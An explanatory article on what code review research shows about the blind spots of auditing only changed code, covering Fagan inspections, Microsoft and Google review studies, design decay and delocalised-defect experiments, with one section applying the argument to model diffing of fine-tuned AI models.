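# What Code Review Research Shows About the Blind Spots of Auditing Only What Changed

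## What a change-focused audit is and what it can leave out

Code review is the practice of having someone other than the author read a program's source code to look for defects and possible improvements. Large programs change many times a day, and reviewers today usually read only the lines that a programmer has added, removed or modified since the last accepted version. In a change-focused audit, the auditor inspects the difference between two versions and accepts the rest without checking it. Some researchers now audit AI models this way too, comparing a new model with the one it came from.

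A change-focused audit saves a lot of reading, but it can miss problems because a program can break at a line nobody touched. Software engineers have studied code review for half a century and have measured some of what it misses. The comparison of AI models is a younger field with few such measurements, so it makes sense to start with code review.

### How a change gets into a program

A programmer changes a program by editing a private copy of it. When the change is ready, a tool compares the copy with the main version and displays the differences as a diff, which marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. A modified line appears as a removed line and an added line. According to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), Facebook also uses "diff" for the submitted set of changes, which Google calls a "changelist", GitHub a "pull request", and most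 open-source projects a "patch".

*Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes what happens next at Google, in the review tool of the same name. The author uploads the change, automatic analysers run over it, and the author sends it to one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment on particular lines of the diff. The author answers or revises, perhaps several times, until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". If the last automatic checks find no problem, the change joins the main program, a step known as committing or merging. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, gives nearly the same sequence as the general pattern.

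Reviewing used to involve much more procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal process from IBM called inspection. A good team had four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. They prepared alone, then met for no more than two hours at a time while one of them talked the others through the material. The team had to cover every piece of logic and follow every branch at least once. Its job was to find errors, and Fagan forbade it to look for solutions during the meeting.

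By 1976, Fagan also had a rule for reviewing changes. After the programmer had fixed the errors, the moderator looked at how much of the material the fixes had touched. If it was more than five per cent, the team inspected everything again. If it was less, the moderator could choose to check only the rework. The report form for a modified module recorded whether the team had inspected all or part of it. It also had separate counts for errors in the changed code and the base code, so the team could report faults it found in the old code.

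Modern code review made that exception the norm. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, define the practice as informal, tool-based, asynchronous (participants don't have to meet at the same time) and focused on code changes. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, trace the term to Cohen and its popularity to a later study by Bacchelli and Bird.

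Reviewed changes are usually small. Sadowski and colleagues studied about 9 million changes at Google and found a median of 24 modified lines and one reviewer, with the whole process typically taking under four hours. Rigby and Bird's earlier *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (2013) compared several companies and found a median of 44 lines at the chip maker AMD, but 263 at Lucent, where teams still held traditional inspections.

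The time required explains the switch. Fagan's planning figure for inspecting the code of operating systems and similar software was 150 lines an hour. At that rate, a team would need about ten minutes for Google's median change, but some 6,700 hours of meetings for a million-line program. At Fagan's maximum of two two-hour sessions a day, those meetings would take more than six years, and the program would change greatly in that time. Google's developers were making over 20,000 changes every working day.

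A reviewer can still look further. In Critique, the surrounding code is a click or two away, and the tool displays test results next to the change. But the diff opens first, and the keyboard shortcuts for moving through files stop only at the modified sections, so the reviewer needs some reason to look elsewhere.

### Three kinds of fault

Suppose a shop's program contains the following function, which works out the average price of the items in an order. A nightly report runs it on every saved order.

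```
def average_price(items):
    total = sum(item.price for item in items)
    return total / len(items)
```

Given an empty list, the function would divide zero by zero and the program would stop with an error. In the old version this cannot happen, because a rule in another file refuses to save an order with nothing in it. Now the shop decides that customers should be able to save an order before they have picked anything, and a programmer makes this change to the rule:

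```
 def can_save(order):
-    return order.has_customer and len(order.items) > 0
+    return order.has_customer
```

The new line does what the shop asked for and still rejects an order that has no customer. The old condition had to be removed, and a reviewer would find no mistake in the changed lines. That night the report crashes at `total / len(items)` when it reaches the first empty order. The diff does not show that line because it is in a file that the change did not touch.

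This is an interaction fault, one that appears only when the change meets an unchanged part. An introduced fault lies wholly inside the change: the programmer might have written `return True`, so that the program accepted orders with no customer at all. An inherited fault was there in the old version and survives in the new one. If `average_price` had always ignored quantities, counting three identical shirts as one, the report would have been wrong before the change and exactly as wrong after it. (Research on code reading has a neighbouring term, the delocalised defect, for one that a reader can find, or find easily, only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code.)

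No order in the old program could make `average_price` fail, so by the definitions above the fault lies in the interaction between old and new code. A strict programmer would object, with some justification, that the function was always defective because it should have guarded against an empty list. This objection shows that calling the old version sound is ambiguous. It may mean that the program never fails under the conditions it actually runs in, or that every part of it would also work under conditions that have not yet occurred. Years of running without trouble are evidence only for the first, and a change can alter the conditions.

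Calls between modules were a known source of errors long before modern code review. Fagan's checklist asked inspectors to check, for every call from one module to another, whether the caller set all the required parameters correctly and correctly handled what was returned. In the error distribution he presented as usual, internal linkage errors made up 18 per cent, second only to logic errors at 44 per cent. The linkage figure includes errors between two newly written modules, so it is not an estimate of how common interaction faults are.

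### What the reviewer has to assume

Anyone who approves a new version on the strength of a diff is relying on an argument, whether or not they would put it this way:

1. The old version was sound.
2. The change is sound.
3. Somebody has checked how the change interacts with the parts that stayed the same.

Therefore the new version is sound.

An inherited fault makes the first premise false, and an introduced fault makes the second false. An interaction fault means that either the third premise was false or the check was poor. Even a careful reading of the diff gives direct evidence only about whether the change is sound.

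A change-focused audit saves less work when it has to check interactions, because that work no longer shrinks with the size of the change. If a change has *k* lines and the rest of the program has *n*, there are *k* × *n* ways to pair a changed line with an unchanged one. For Google's median change in a program of a million lines, that is 24 million pairs. Nearly all of them are irrelevant and reviewers ignore them, but it is hard to know which few matter. Nothing in the two versions of `can_save`, for example, points to `average_price`. Automatic tests help because they run the change together with everything else, but programmers who wrote the tests while empty orders were impossible had little reason to include one.

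Confidence in the old version usually comes from earlier reviews, in which reviewers read a diff and took the preceding version as given. If they miss an interaction fault, it becomes an inherited fault at the next review, and later diffs won't contain it unless somebody happens to edit that line.

### The same audit for AI models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs improve. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them the way people read code. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, called the base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as conversations that show how an assistant should answer. The fine-tuned model is roughly like a new version of a program, with the base model as the old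 version.

Model diffing, the counterpart of reading a code diff, means finding how two models differ by comparing their weights, their outputs, or their internal activity (the intermediate numbers they compute while processing a text). Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* gave an early public description of it as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts. In a 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced the idea to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018 and drew the same parallel with incremental software review.

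Auditing only what changed leaves less to inspect. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, when a programmer with a diff would read only the 50 lines that had changed. A comparison might also turn up a change that nobody had anticipated, whereas a fixed set of evaluations can detect only what its designers thought to measure, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out.

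Some early evidence suggests that the difference is small. In a Transformer Circuits Thread note, researchers compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder, a tool that learns from the internal activity of both models which concepts they share and which only one has. Of 1 million concepts, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, or about one per cent in total. The researchers called the work very preliminary, and most of the exclusive concepts made no immediate sense to them. An auditor with ten thousand items to review, many of them obscure, is better off than one with a million, but still has a much harder job than the programmer with 50 lines.

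Anthropic also offers an analogy that contains the whole inference. An editor vetting the new edition of a trusted encyclopedia reads just the new entries, since these are "the only place new errors could have been introduced". The word "trusted" supplies the soundness of the old version. The claim about new errors leaves interactions out altogether, and as a general claim it is false. Let the old edition state that four planets have rings, and let a new entry correctly describe a fifth: the sentence that is now wrong is one the editor skips. (Anthropic does present its tool as a way of screening for differences that deserve a closer look, and says outright that it is no silver bullet.)

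A diff between two models is less clear-cut than a diff between two versions of a program. In a program, the border between changed and unchanged lines is exact. Fine-tuning can shift a great many weights slightly, so what counts as "unchanged" depends on the tool used for the comparison. In the same crosscoder experiment, for example, the two models represented most of their shared concepts in almost the same way, but for a few thousand the match was very weak or even reversed. The researchers suspected, but did not investigate in depth, that the fine-tuned model was putting an old concept to a new use, which would be similar to `average_price` receiving its first empty list.

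Interaction faults may be easier to find in models than in code, because auditors can compare the models' outputs, and these faults change how a model behaves. The two versions of the shop's program also give different results on an empty order, but only if someone thinks of trying one. Even a perfect comparison will miss an inherited fault when both versions behave the same way. The old and new programs print the same wrong average, and a base model and its fine-tuned descendant can give the same wrong answer.

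### Comments, detection rates and latent bugs

Studies of code review count different things under similar names. Reviewers' comments are the easiest to count because the tools keep every one; Sadowski and colleagues had about 13 million from Google. Comments are good evidence of where reviewers' attention went, but they don't show how many defects nobody noticed.

For that one needs the detection rate, the share of all defects present that the reviewers find. Fagan gave it as a formula under the name of error detection efficiency:

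detection rate = errors found by the inspection ÷ total errors in the product before the inspection × 100

Calculating the share of defects that a review finds requires knowing the total, which is hard to establish. An experimenter can plant a known number of defects in a piece of code and see how many the readers find. Fagan instead counted the errors that turned up after inspection. For a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit testing found another 8. Nothing more turned up in later testing or in six months of use, which gave a rate of 82 per cent. The true rate can only have been the same or lower, because the total leaves out any error that no user triggered in those months.

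The remaining measure uses latent bugs, which are defects that pass review and that somebody fixes later. Researchers trace each fix back to the change that introduced the defect. These faults had real consequences, but the method covers only those that someone ran into, understood and repaired, and it needs years of project history. In such a study, the shop's crash would count as a failure of review. Yet the reviewer of `can_save` may have left three sensible comments about naming, and might have scored 100 per cent in an experiment with a single defect planted in the changed line.

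## Microsoft and Google: what reviewers comment on and what they need to know

Microsoft and Google have both let researchers study their code reviewers. At Microsoft, only about one review comment in seven concerned a defect. This doesn't prove that reviewers are bad at finding bugs, though people often take it as proof. The interviews and surveys behind the figure are more informative, because they suggest that reviewers of changes are likely to miss bugs that take knowledge of code outside the diff to find.

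### What Microsoft's reviewers wrote

The best-known study is Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Microsoft's teams had recently adopted a review tool called CodeFlow, which lists the changed files and shows a diff of whichever one the reviewer has open. Bacchelli and Bird sat with 10 developers and seven testers from 16 product teams while each reviewed a change that had just come in. They asked the reviewers to explain what they were doing as if to a newcomer, and interviewed them afterwards. They later surveyed managers and programmers, and heard back from 165 managers and 873 programmers.

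To find out what reviews produce, they randomly sampled 200 discussion threads from CodeFlow's records. They printed each of the 570 comments on a card and sorted the cards into groups without choosing the groups beforehand.

Finding defects was the top motive for code review, ranked first by 44 per cent of respondents in each survey. Among programmers, 39 per cent put code improvement first, which covers matters such as readability and dead code that don't affect correctness. But in the review comments, code improvements were the largest group, with 165 comments or 29 per cent, followed by questions and answers about what a change meant. Defects ranked fourth of nine categories, with 78 comments or 14 per cent. Of those, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement, while only six concerned high-level problems and five concerned security.

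The 14 per cent is rough even as a share of comments, because Bacchelli and Bird sampled only threads with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out a wrong operator and the author corrected it without replying, the sample excluded that thread. A long argument about a variable's name also added more comments to the sample than a bug that the author acknowledged at once.

Bacchelli and Bird suggested that the gap between motive and outcome exists because reviewers often don't understand a change well enough to find deep problems in it. They preferred this to other explanations they considered, such as that the sample might be too small, that changes might contain fewer real defects than small blemishes, or that programmers might think of improvements as defects. Some interviewees complained that colleagues looked only for easy errors. Others admitted that in code outside their own area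 they looked for obvious bugs, such as poor exception handling. A senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and far more than code improvement.

This explanation is plausible, but Bacchelli and Bird dismissed the one about blemishes too quickly, since both could be true. A change may well contain more awkward names than bugs by the time a programmer sends it out, and nothing in the interviews rules that out.

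Developers continued to complain about shallow comments. *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a new survey, answered by 911 Microsoft developers, in which code improvement and finding defects again topped the list of motives for code review. Five of the developers they interviewed said it was hard to get insightful feedback, and some said reviewers dwelt on insignificant details.

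### Reading more than the change

Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that they had trouble understanding both the reason for a change and the code around it. In the survey, 91 per cent said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. One respondent said that reviewing even a small, unfamiliar change often means reading "much more code than that being reviewed". Another listed what a reviewer has to learn about a file, including its purpose and its invariants, which are the conditions the program relies on staying true.

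In the shop program, `average_price` relied on the invariant that every saved order contained at least one item, and the change to `can_save` removed that invariant. A reviewer who has never seen the nightly report will read the diff as a harmless simplification, but someone who maintains the report might think of empty orders at once. The diff is only one line long, but its length is a poor guide to how much a reviewer needs to know.

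Microsoft's reviewers tried to fill the gaps by reading the author's description, running the changed code or sending emails, and between 20 and 40 per cent of the time they talked to the author in person. CodeFlow and similar tools offered little beyond the diff, comments and syntax highlighting. Talking to the author is a good way to learn why a change exists, but it is less reliable for discovering a forgotten dependency, since an author who remembered it would probably have dealt with it already.

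In the survey, 82 per cent of the programmers said that reviewers who know the code write different comments. They described these comments as deeper and more likely to concern subtle defects. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), a two-page summary by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford of a talk about reviewing at Microsoft, reports that code authors found only 33 per cent of comments useful when the reviewers had not seen that part of the code before. By the reviewers' third review of the same part, the figure was about 67 per cent, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average.

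The research on reviewers' experience comes from *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), by Bosu, Greiler and Bird, according to slides for Czerwonka's talk *Bridging Gaps between Research and Industry in Software Engineering*. Seven developers rated 145 comments they had received on their own changes. The researchers labelled another 844 by hand, built an automatic classifier, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 34.5 per cent of comments overall were not useful, so reviewers on their third visit did about as well as everyone else.

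The classifier judged a comment's usefulness by whether the programmer then changed nearby lines and whether someone marked the discussion as resolved, two signals the interviews had suggested. These are sensible ways to tell whether a comment was worth the programmer's time, but they work less well for interaction faults. Suppose a reviewer commented on `can_save` that empty orders would break the nightly report, and the programmer fixed `average_price` in response. The fix would be in another file, so no lines near the comment would change.

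Comments about inherited faults fared worse. A few of the comments that the seven developers rated were about old code in the same file that was unrelated to the change. The developers rated these comments "not useful" if they saw no prospect of acting on them straight away. This is fair from their point of view, because they had a change to finish, but it means that a reviewer who reads past the diff and finds an old bug may get no credit for it. By contrast, Fagan's 1976 inspection form had a column for such errors.

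The rise from 33 to 67 per cent also doesn't show that two earlier reviews are enough to learn a piece of code. People who review the same part three times often work on it too, and may have learned it that way. According to Czerwonka's slides, new reviewers need six to twelve months to become as productive as the rest of the team.

Another problem with relying on familiar reviewers is that companies choose them for their knowledge of the changed files. Sadowski and colleagues describe how Google's Critique tool looks for the smallest set of people who can approve all the files in a change, favoring those who have recently edited or reviewed them. For a change to `can_save`, this would be someone who knows the rules for saving orders. The person who knows the nightly report might work on another team, and the tool would have no basis for suggesting them. Familiarity with the changed code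 should help reviewers find introduced faults, but finding interaction faults also calls for familiarity with whatever depends on that code. Neither the Microsoft figures nor Google's method of choosing reviewers addresses this directly.

### A share of comments is not a detection rate

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* is a two-page paper whose title is probably better known than its text. The text makes a weaker claim than the title, that reviews "often do not find functionality defects that should block a code submission". It supports this by reporting that only about 15 per cent of comments indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern long-term maintainability. Czerwonka's slides credit both figures to Bosu and colleagues, whose seven developers also sorted their 145 comments by type. If the 15 per cent comes from that sorting, it amounts to about 22 comments.

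A larger sample would not justify the title, as the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out in reply. The post compares the figure to a statistic about smoking. Only about 15 per cent of smokers get lung cancer, but smoking causes more than 80 per cent of lung cancers. The first percentage is a share of smokers and the second is a share of lung cancers. In code review, the share of comments that concern defects is measured against all comments, while the detection rate is measured against all defects present. Microsoft's records contain the number of comments but not the number of defects present.

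Suppose reviewers write 100 comments, and 14 of them each identify a different, real defect. If the code had 20 defects, the reviewers found 70 per cent of them. If it had 140, they found 10 per cent. In both cases, 14 per cent of the comments are about defects. That share can also change while detection stays the same. If an automatic checker took over 72 of the comments about style, the reviewers would write 28 comments, and half of them would be about defects, but the reviewers would still have found only 14 defects.

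| Defects present | Comments about defects | Other comments | Share of comments | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 86 | 14% | 70% |
| 140 | 14 | 86 | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 50% | 70% |

So the reply is right about the main point, but its numbers need some care. It argues that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would have received a comment about a defect. If 15 per cent of comments are about defects, four comments per review gives an average of 0.6 defect comments, but some reviews would get two or three and others none. If every review had exactly four comments, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of being about a defect, about 48 per cent of reviews (1 − 0.85⁴) would have at least one defect comment. The share would be lower if defect comments cluster in a few bad changes.

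Entropic Thoughts also cites a book for the claim that reviewers find roughly one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of the day, if they don't read too fast. That may make review worth the time, but it isn't a detection rate either, because a reviewer could keep up that pace in very poor code and still miss most of its defects. Another figure in the post, that review finds an additional 60 per cent of defects for 15 per cent more time, does measure the share of defects found. But it comes from a book published in 2003, a decade before Bacchelli and Bird studied CodeFlow, so it doesn't show how well Microsoft's reviewers were doing.

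Taken literally, the title is false, because some of the comments did identify bugs. We cannot tell from the Microsoft data whether reviewers find most bugs or few of them. The kind of defect that reviewers mention would be better support for the title, since 65 of Bacchelli and Bird's 78 defect comments were about small logical errors. But reviewers may have missed deeper problems, or there may have been few to find. The interviews and surveys suggest that reviewers missed them, and are better evidence for a blind spot than any of the percentages.

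Czerwonka and colleagues also argued that code review takes a lot of time, and the reply weakens that argument less. They cite a survey in which developers spent six hours a week reviewing, and a median wait of about 24 hours for all the necessary approvals. They wanted companies to apply review more precisely instead of treating every change alike. To decide where review is worth the time, a company would need to know how many bugs reviewers catch and miss in different kinds of change.

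### What Google wants from review

Sadowski and colleagues interviewed one of Google's first employees, who had introduced code review at the company. The employee said its main purpose was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Google was moving from research code, which people write quickly to try out an idea, to production code that future engineers would have to read and learn from. Review also meant that more than one person would know each piece of code, so the company was less likely to lose that knowledge when an employee left. The employee said it was great if reviewers found bugs, but that this was not the foremost reason for review.

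At Google, a change needs the approval of someone who owns that part of the code, and someone has to vouch for its "readability", largely meaning that it follows the company's conventions. One reviewer can usually meet whichever of these requirements the author can't. Sadowski and colleagues found in interviews that people's expectations of a review also depend on who wrote the change and who is reviewing it. Interviewees associated project leads with education and maintaining norms, and other teams with gatekeeping. They mentioned preventing accidents mainly in connection with reviews between teammates.

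The study drew on 12 interviews and Google's review records. More than a tenth of the changes modified a single line, and most received no comment apart from the approval. The researchers also wrote to 98 engineers who had recently sent out a change, and 44 replied. All 44 agreed code review at Google was valuable, but only two said the comments on their change had found a bug.

Two out of 44 sounds damning, and it invites the same mistake as the Microsoft figures. It is a share of changes, where Microsoft's 14 per cent was a share of comments, so the two are not comparable. Nor is it a detection rate. If four of the 44 changes contained a bug when they reached the reviewer, the reviewers caught half. If 20 did, they caught a tenth. With a median change of only 24 lines, many will have had no bug in them at all. And even a yield this low could be worth having. If it held for all of the roughly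 20,000 changes that Google's developers made each working day, reviewers would have been finding bugs in about 900 of them daily. (With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.)

Reviewers at Google also see a change only after automatic tools have caught some of the bugs. When Sadowski and colleagues wrote, Critique used 110 analysers, programs that check code for problems ranging from style violations to known error patterns. Five of these were frameworks for hundreds of additional checks. Authors see the results before they send a change out, so they can fix problems before a reviewer sees them. Any remaining warnings appear next to the human comments in a different colour. A reviewer can click "Please fix" on a warning, and either side can click "Not useful". If an analyser gets too many "Not useful" clicks, Google repairs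 it or turns it off. Google also runs tests related to the change, and if one fails, the author has to override it explicitly to go ahead.

This is close to what Bacchelli and Bird recommended. They thought tools should check for conventions, typing errors and dead code so that reviewers could look for deeper and subtler defects. That hope is reasonable, but the Google study didn't measure whether reviewers used the time saved that way. Two bugs in 44 changes are too few to judge how subtle the bugs were.

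Review may reduce defects more in the long run than it does on the day. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers see many more files through editing and reviewing together than through editing alone, and that the total grows the longer they stay at the company. Someone who reviewed the nightly report last year may remember it when reviewing a change to `can_save`. If Bacchelli and Bird are right that missing context is the main obstacle, a review that finds nothing can still make the reviewer better at later reviews, a benefit that comment counts don't measure.

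### When every small change passes

Google strongly encourages its developers to make small changes, and at Microsoft the share of useful comments began to fall noticeably once a change touched 20 or more files. But splitting work into small changes also divides responsibility for the whole.

Suppose the shop adds a special case to its pricing code every week, such as a student discount, free delivery above a certain amount, or a different rule for gift cards. Each diff is three lines long and does what the shop asked for. After two years there are a hundred special cases, and no one can say what a student pays for a gift card. Any reviewer would have sent it all back if it had arrived as a single change. The reviewers were careful, but each one compared the new version only with the one before it, and nobody's job was to compare it with the version from two years ago. If each of a hundred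 changes makes the code 1 per cent more complicated, together they make it 2.7 times as complicated.

The most direct evidence that something like this happens comes from open-source projects. In *How Does Modern Code Review Impact Software Design Degradation?* (2020), Uchôa, Barbosa and colleagues examined 14,971 reviewed changes that seven projects had accepted. They used a tool that looks for 27 types of symptom of poor design, and counted the symptoms before and after each change. Ten types were small-scale, such as an overlong method or an unexplained number in the code. The other 17 were large-scale, such as a class (a unit of code that groups data with the operations on it) with too many responsibilities.

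| Effect of the accepted change | Large-scale symptoms | Small-scale symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| More symptoms | 33% | 47% |
| Fewer symptoms | 12% | 15% |
| No difference | 55% | 38% |

Changes that added symptoms outnumbered those that removed them by about 2.6 to 1 for large-scale symptoms and about 3.3 to 1 for small-scale ones. One review in the study shows how this can happen. Over 22 revisions of a change to the jgit project, the discussion was mostly about what the code should do, possible side effects and tests. The first comment on the design came after 16 revisions, when the reviewer objected to one parameter. The author disagreed and the reviewer let it go. By the end, the number of symptoms in the two affected files had risen from 60 to 73, and nobody had mentioned most of them.

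These figures probably overstate the decay. The study's "density" measure is a plain count, so a growing project will tend to collect more symptoms even if its code is no worse per line. Counting changes also ignores their size, and one large clean-up can undo dozens of small additions. The study did not compare reviewed code with unreviewed code, which might have decayed faster. It also included only accepted changes, so it left out the bad ones that reviewers rejected. *Predicting Design Impactful Changes in Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that symptoms of degradation often lead to rejection, although review alone is not enough to prevent decay.

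Setting out to improve the design seems to help. Uchôa and colleagues classified 1,779 of the reviews by hand and found that large-scale symptoms increased in 50 per cent of those with an explicit aim of improving the design and in 58 per cent of the rest. Talking about design had no such benefit. Symptoms increased in 65 per cent of reviews where developers discussed how a change would affect the design, against 51 per cent where they didn't. The researchers suspected that badly structured code attracts discussion, rather than discussion making the code worse.

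Most reviews of changes that significantly affect a program's architecture, meaning the way it divides into parts and how the parts depend on each other, don't discuss that effect. In *The Impact of Code Review on Architectural Changes*, Paixao, Krinke and colleagues (2021) searched 18,400 reviews from seven open-source systems for changes to the architecture. They read all 731 reviews where the effect was significant and found that developers had discussed it in only 31 per cent. Developers who received feedback on the architecture addressed it in 73 per cent of cases, so the lack of discussion wasn't because comments were futile.

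*Are Developers Aware of the Architectural Impact of Their Changes?* (2017), an earlier study of four systems by the same group, found a similar lack of discussion. It also found that developers were more aware of a change's effect when it improved the architecture than when it made it worse. This is a problem for anyone hoping that review will catch decay. Developers usually intend the improvements they make and so mention them in the description, whereas damage tends to be a side effect.

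Even these studies provide more evidence about large changes than small ones. In another 3,440 of the 18,400 reviews, the architectural measurements changed by less than the threshold for a significant effect, and the researchers did not read those reviews. If a program decays through many changes that are each too small to notice, most of the decay would be in those unread reviews.

This kind of decay makes later faults harder to see, though it is not a fault itself. The shop's overgrown pricing code may still give the right answer every time. But when more parts of a program depend on each other, a changed line can affect more unchanged lines, so the reviewer of the next small diff needs to know more to judge it.

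Recent reports from both companies suggest that these pressures are growing. In *Enhancing Code Quality at Scale with AI-Powered Code Reviews* (2025), Microsoft described reviewers who often spend time on syntax and naming while architectural decisions and security get overlooked or delayed, much as the senior developer had complained twelve years earlier. Microsoft responded with an AI reviewer, which by then took part in over 90 per cent of its pull requests, more than 600,000 a month. In early experiments, the median pull request was finished 10 to 20 per cent sooner. The company gave examples of bugs the AI had caught, but no detection rate for either the AI or human reviewers.

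AI now writes about 75 per cent of new code at Google, up from about 50 per cent the year before, and engineers then review it, according to NE Herald's *AI is writing 75% of Google's code now* (2026). In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes how this affected one team there. A rewrite had produced a pull request too large for any single reviewer to grasp, so the team split it up. Reviewers approved some pieces while related ones were still waiting, and the pieces came to depend on each other in ways nobody could untangle. By the end of the week the main version was broken and "nothing was testable as a whole". Boonstra also saw developers facing a constant stream of tiny approvals start clicking "Approve" by reflex. The team now attaches to every pull request an AI-written guide that lists what the change might break.

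## Experiments on defects that require reading several parts of the code

Researchers who plant defects in code can count the ones reviewers miss, which review records don't show. Two groups have done this to study delocalised defects, which readers find by connecting several parts of the code. In the first group's experiments, readers often needed information from outside the code they were checking, and they missed many of the defects that required it. In the second group's experiment, the change contained everything readers needed, and delocalised defects were only slightly harder to find than others. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so their results are hard to compare.

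### Twenty defects in a library program

*Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2000) reported the first experiment. It concerned object-oriented programs, which consist of classes, each with its own short functions, called methods. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes this experiment and two later ones in much more detail.

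The participants were 47 third-year computing students at the University of Strathclyde. They had just spent six weeks writing a Java program for a lending library. Their lecturer then added about 200 lines that let people reserve videos, and the students had up to two hours to find the defects in this new code. The students worked in two groups, and each group's copy had ten defects. Some were the lecturer's accidental mistakes and the rest were planted. Six students dropped out, leaving 41 sets of results.

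On average, students found between six and seven of the ten defects, but the discovery rates for individual defects ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Dunsmore looked for what the defects that were hard to find had in common. Finding nine of the 20 defects required information from outside the 200 lines. The average discovery rate for those nine was 51 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the other 11.

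One of the nine was in a method named `purge`, which should delete reservations whose date has passed. Slightly simplified, the faulty line and the correct one look like this:

```
if (today.after(reservation))              // faulty
if (today.after(reservation.getDate()))    // correct
```

The faulty line compares today's date with a reservation instead of with the reservation's date. It reads almost like English, and it compiles because `after` accepts any object. To see the mistake, a student had to know what `after` does with a reservation and that the reservation's date must be requested explicitly. Neither fact was in the method itself. Half of the students whose copy had this defect found it.

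Dunsmore took the idea of delocalisation from earlier work by Soloway and colleagues on how programmers understand code. Soloway's group had observed that people who see only part of a plan infer the rest from that part, often wrongly. A reader of `purge` who assumes that `after` can handle a reservation makes this mistake.

One defect, which deleted items from a list while looping through it, was identical in both copies, and nobody in either group found it. It therefore counts as two zeros in the 51 per cent average for delocalised defects, which rises to 65 per cent without it. The median for delocalised defects is 50 per cent with or without it, compared with 83 per cent for the other 11 defects. A more serious problem is that the researchers had no hypothesis about delocalisation when they ran the experiment. They noticed the pattern afterwards, in a set of 20 defects that differed in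 many other ways.

Two of the nine defects were exceptions. Every student found one, and 91 per cent found the other. Both clashed with the class diagram the students had in front of them and with what they knew about libraries. This fits what Microsoft's reviewers said about familiar code, since a reader who already knows the missing fact doesn't have to look for it.

To see whether professionals had the same trouble, Dunsmore surveyed software engineers in industry. Thirteen volunteers replied, which is too few to establish much. Twelve of them said that the information needed to identify problematic defects was spread over several classes, and none said it was all in one method.

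### Systematic reading

Dunsmore and colleagues concluded that people inspecting object-oriented code need help choosing what to read, deciding what order to read it in, and understanding the parts they don't read.

Choosing what to read, or chunking, means dividing a program into pieces that are small enough to inspect and have few dependencies on the rest. This is difficult when every class uses several others. Reviewers of diffs don't make this choice, because they read whatever the programmer changed, however many dependencies it has.

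Reading order matters because it is easier to check a method after learning what the methods it calls do. Most students seem to have read from top to bottom. One defect was a call to `purge` a few lines too early, and `purge` was defined further down. Only six of 18 students found this defect, and five of the six did so much later than its position in the code would suggest. The defect is delocalised by the usual definition, but it isn't one of the nine because both pieces of code were within the 200 lines. Reclassifying it would widen the gap to 49 per cent against 80 per cent.

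The hardest problem is the code that nobody reads. Code refers to other code, which refers to more code, and Dunsmore thought that following every non-local reference could easily turn a 200-line inspection into one of 2,000 lines. The proposed solution was for inspectors to write summaries as they went. They would start with the classes and methods that depended least on others, and describe in a sentence or two what each method did. If a method used something from elsewhere, they would follow the reference until they understood it well enough to finish the description. Later inspectors could then read the summary instead of the code.

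Just writing the summary can expose a defect. The thesis gives the example of a method that checks whether an email address belongs to a registered user. It sets `found` to false, searches the list of users, and sets `found` to false again when it finds a match. A hurried reader may well see what the programmer meant and miss the error, but someone who has to describe the method ends up writing that it returns false whether or not the address matches.

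The second experiment tested this method on two additions to a hotel booking program, and 53 of the 64 students completed it. Each student inspected one addition in whatever way they liked, then inspected the other systematically two weeks later. When reading systematically, students found an average of 3.9 of the 13 defects in one addition and 3.4 of the 10 in the other, compared with 3.4 and 3.0 when reading freely. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because everyone used the systematic method second, practice alone could explain a gain this small.

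The results for individual defects were mixed. Free readers missed three defects entirely, all of them delocalised, while between 12 and 32 per cent of systematic readers found each one. But when a call passed its values to a method in the wrong order, 75 per cent of free readers noticed, against 32 per cent of systematic readers. The systematic readers had already studied the method and written a summary of it. They only had to look back, but Dunsmore suspected that the fixed reading order discouraged them from doing so. A reviewer who once knew the relevant part of a program may likewise approve a bad change to it because they see no reason to check.

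### Checklists and use cases

In *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood compared systematic reading with two alternatives. One was a checklist of 18 questions, which they based on the defects in their first two experiments. The questions included whether a method used all its parameters, the values that a caller passes to it.

The other alternative starts from use cases, which describe something a person does with the program, such as cancelling a flight. The reader makes up a few scenarios, such as trying to cancel after the flight has left, and works out what should happen in each. The reader then follows each scenario through a diagram that shows which parts of the program call which others, and checks that the methods under inspection along the way do the right thing.

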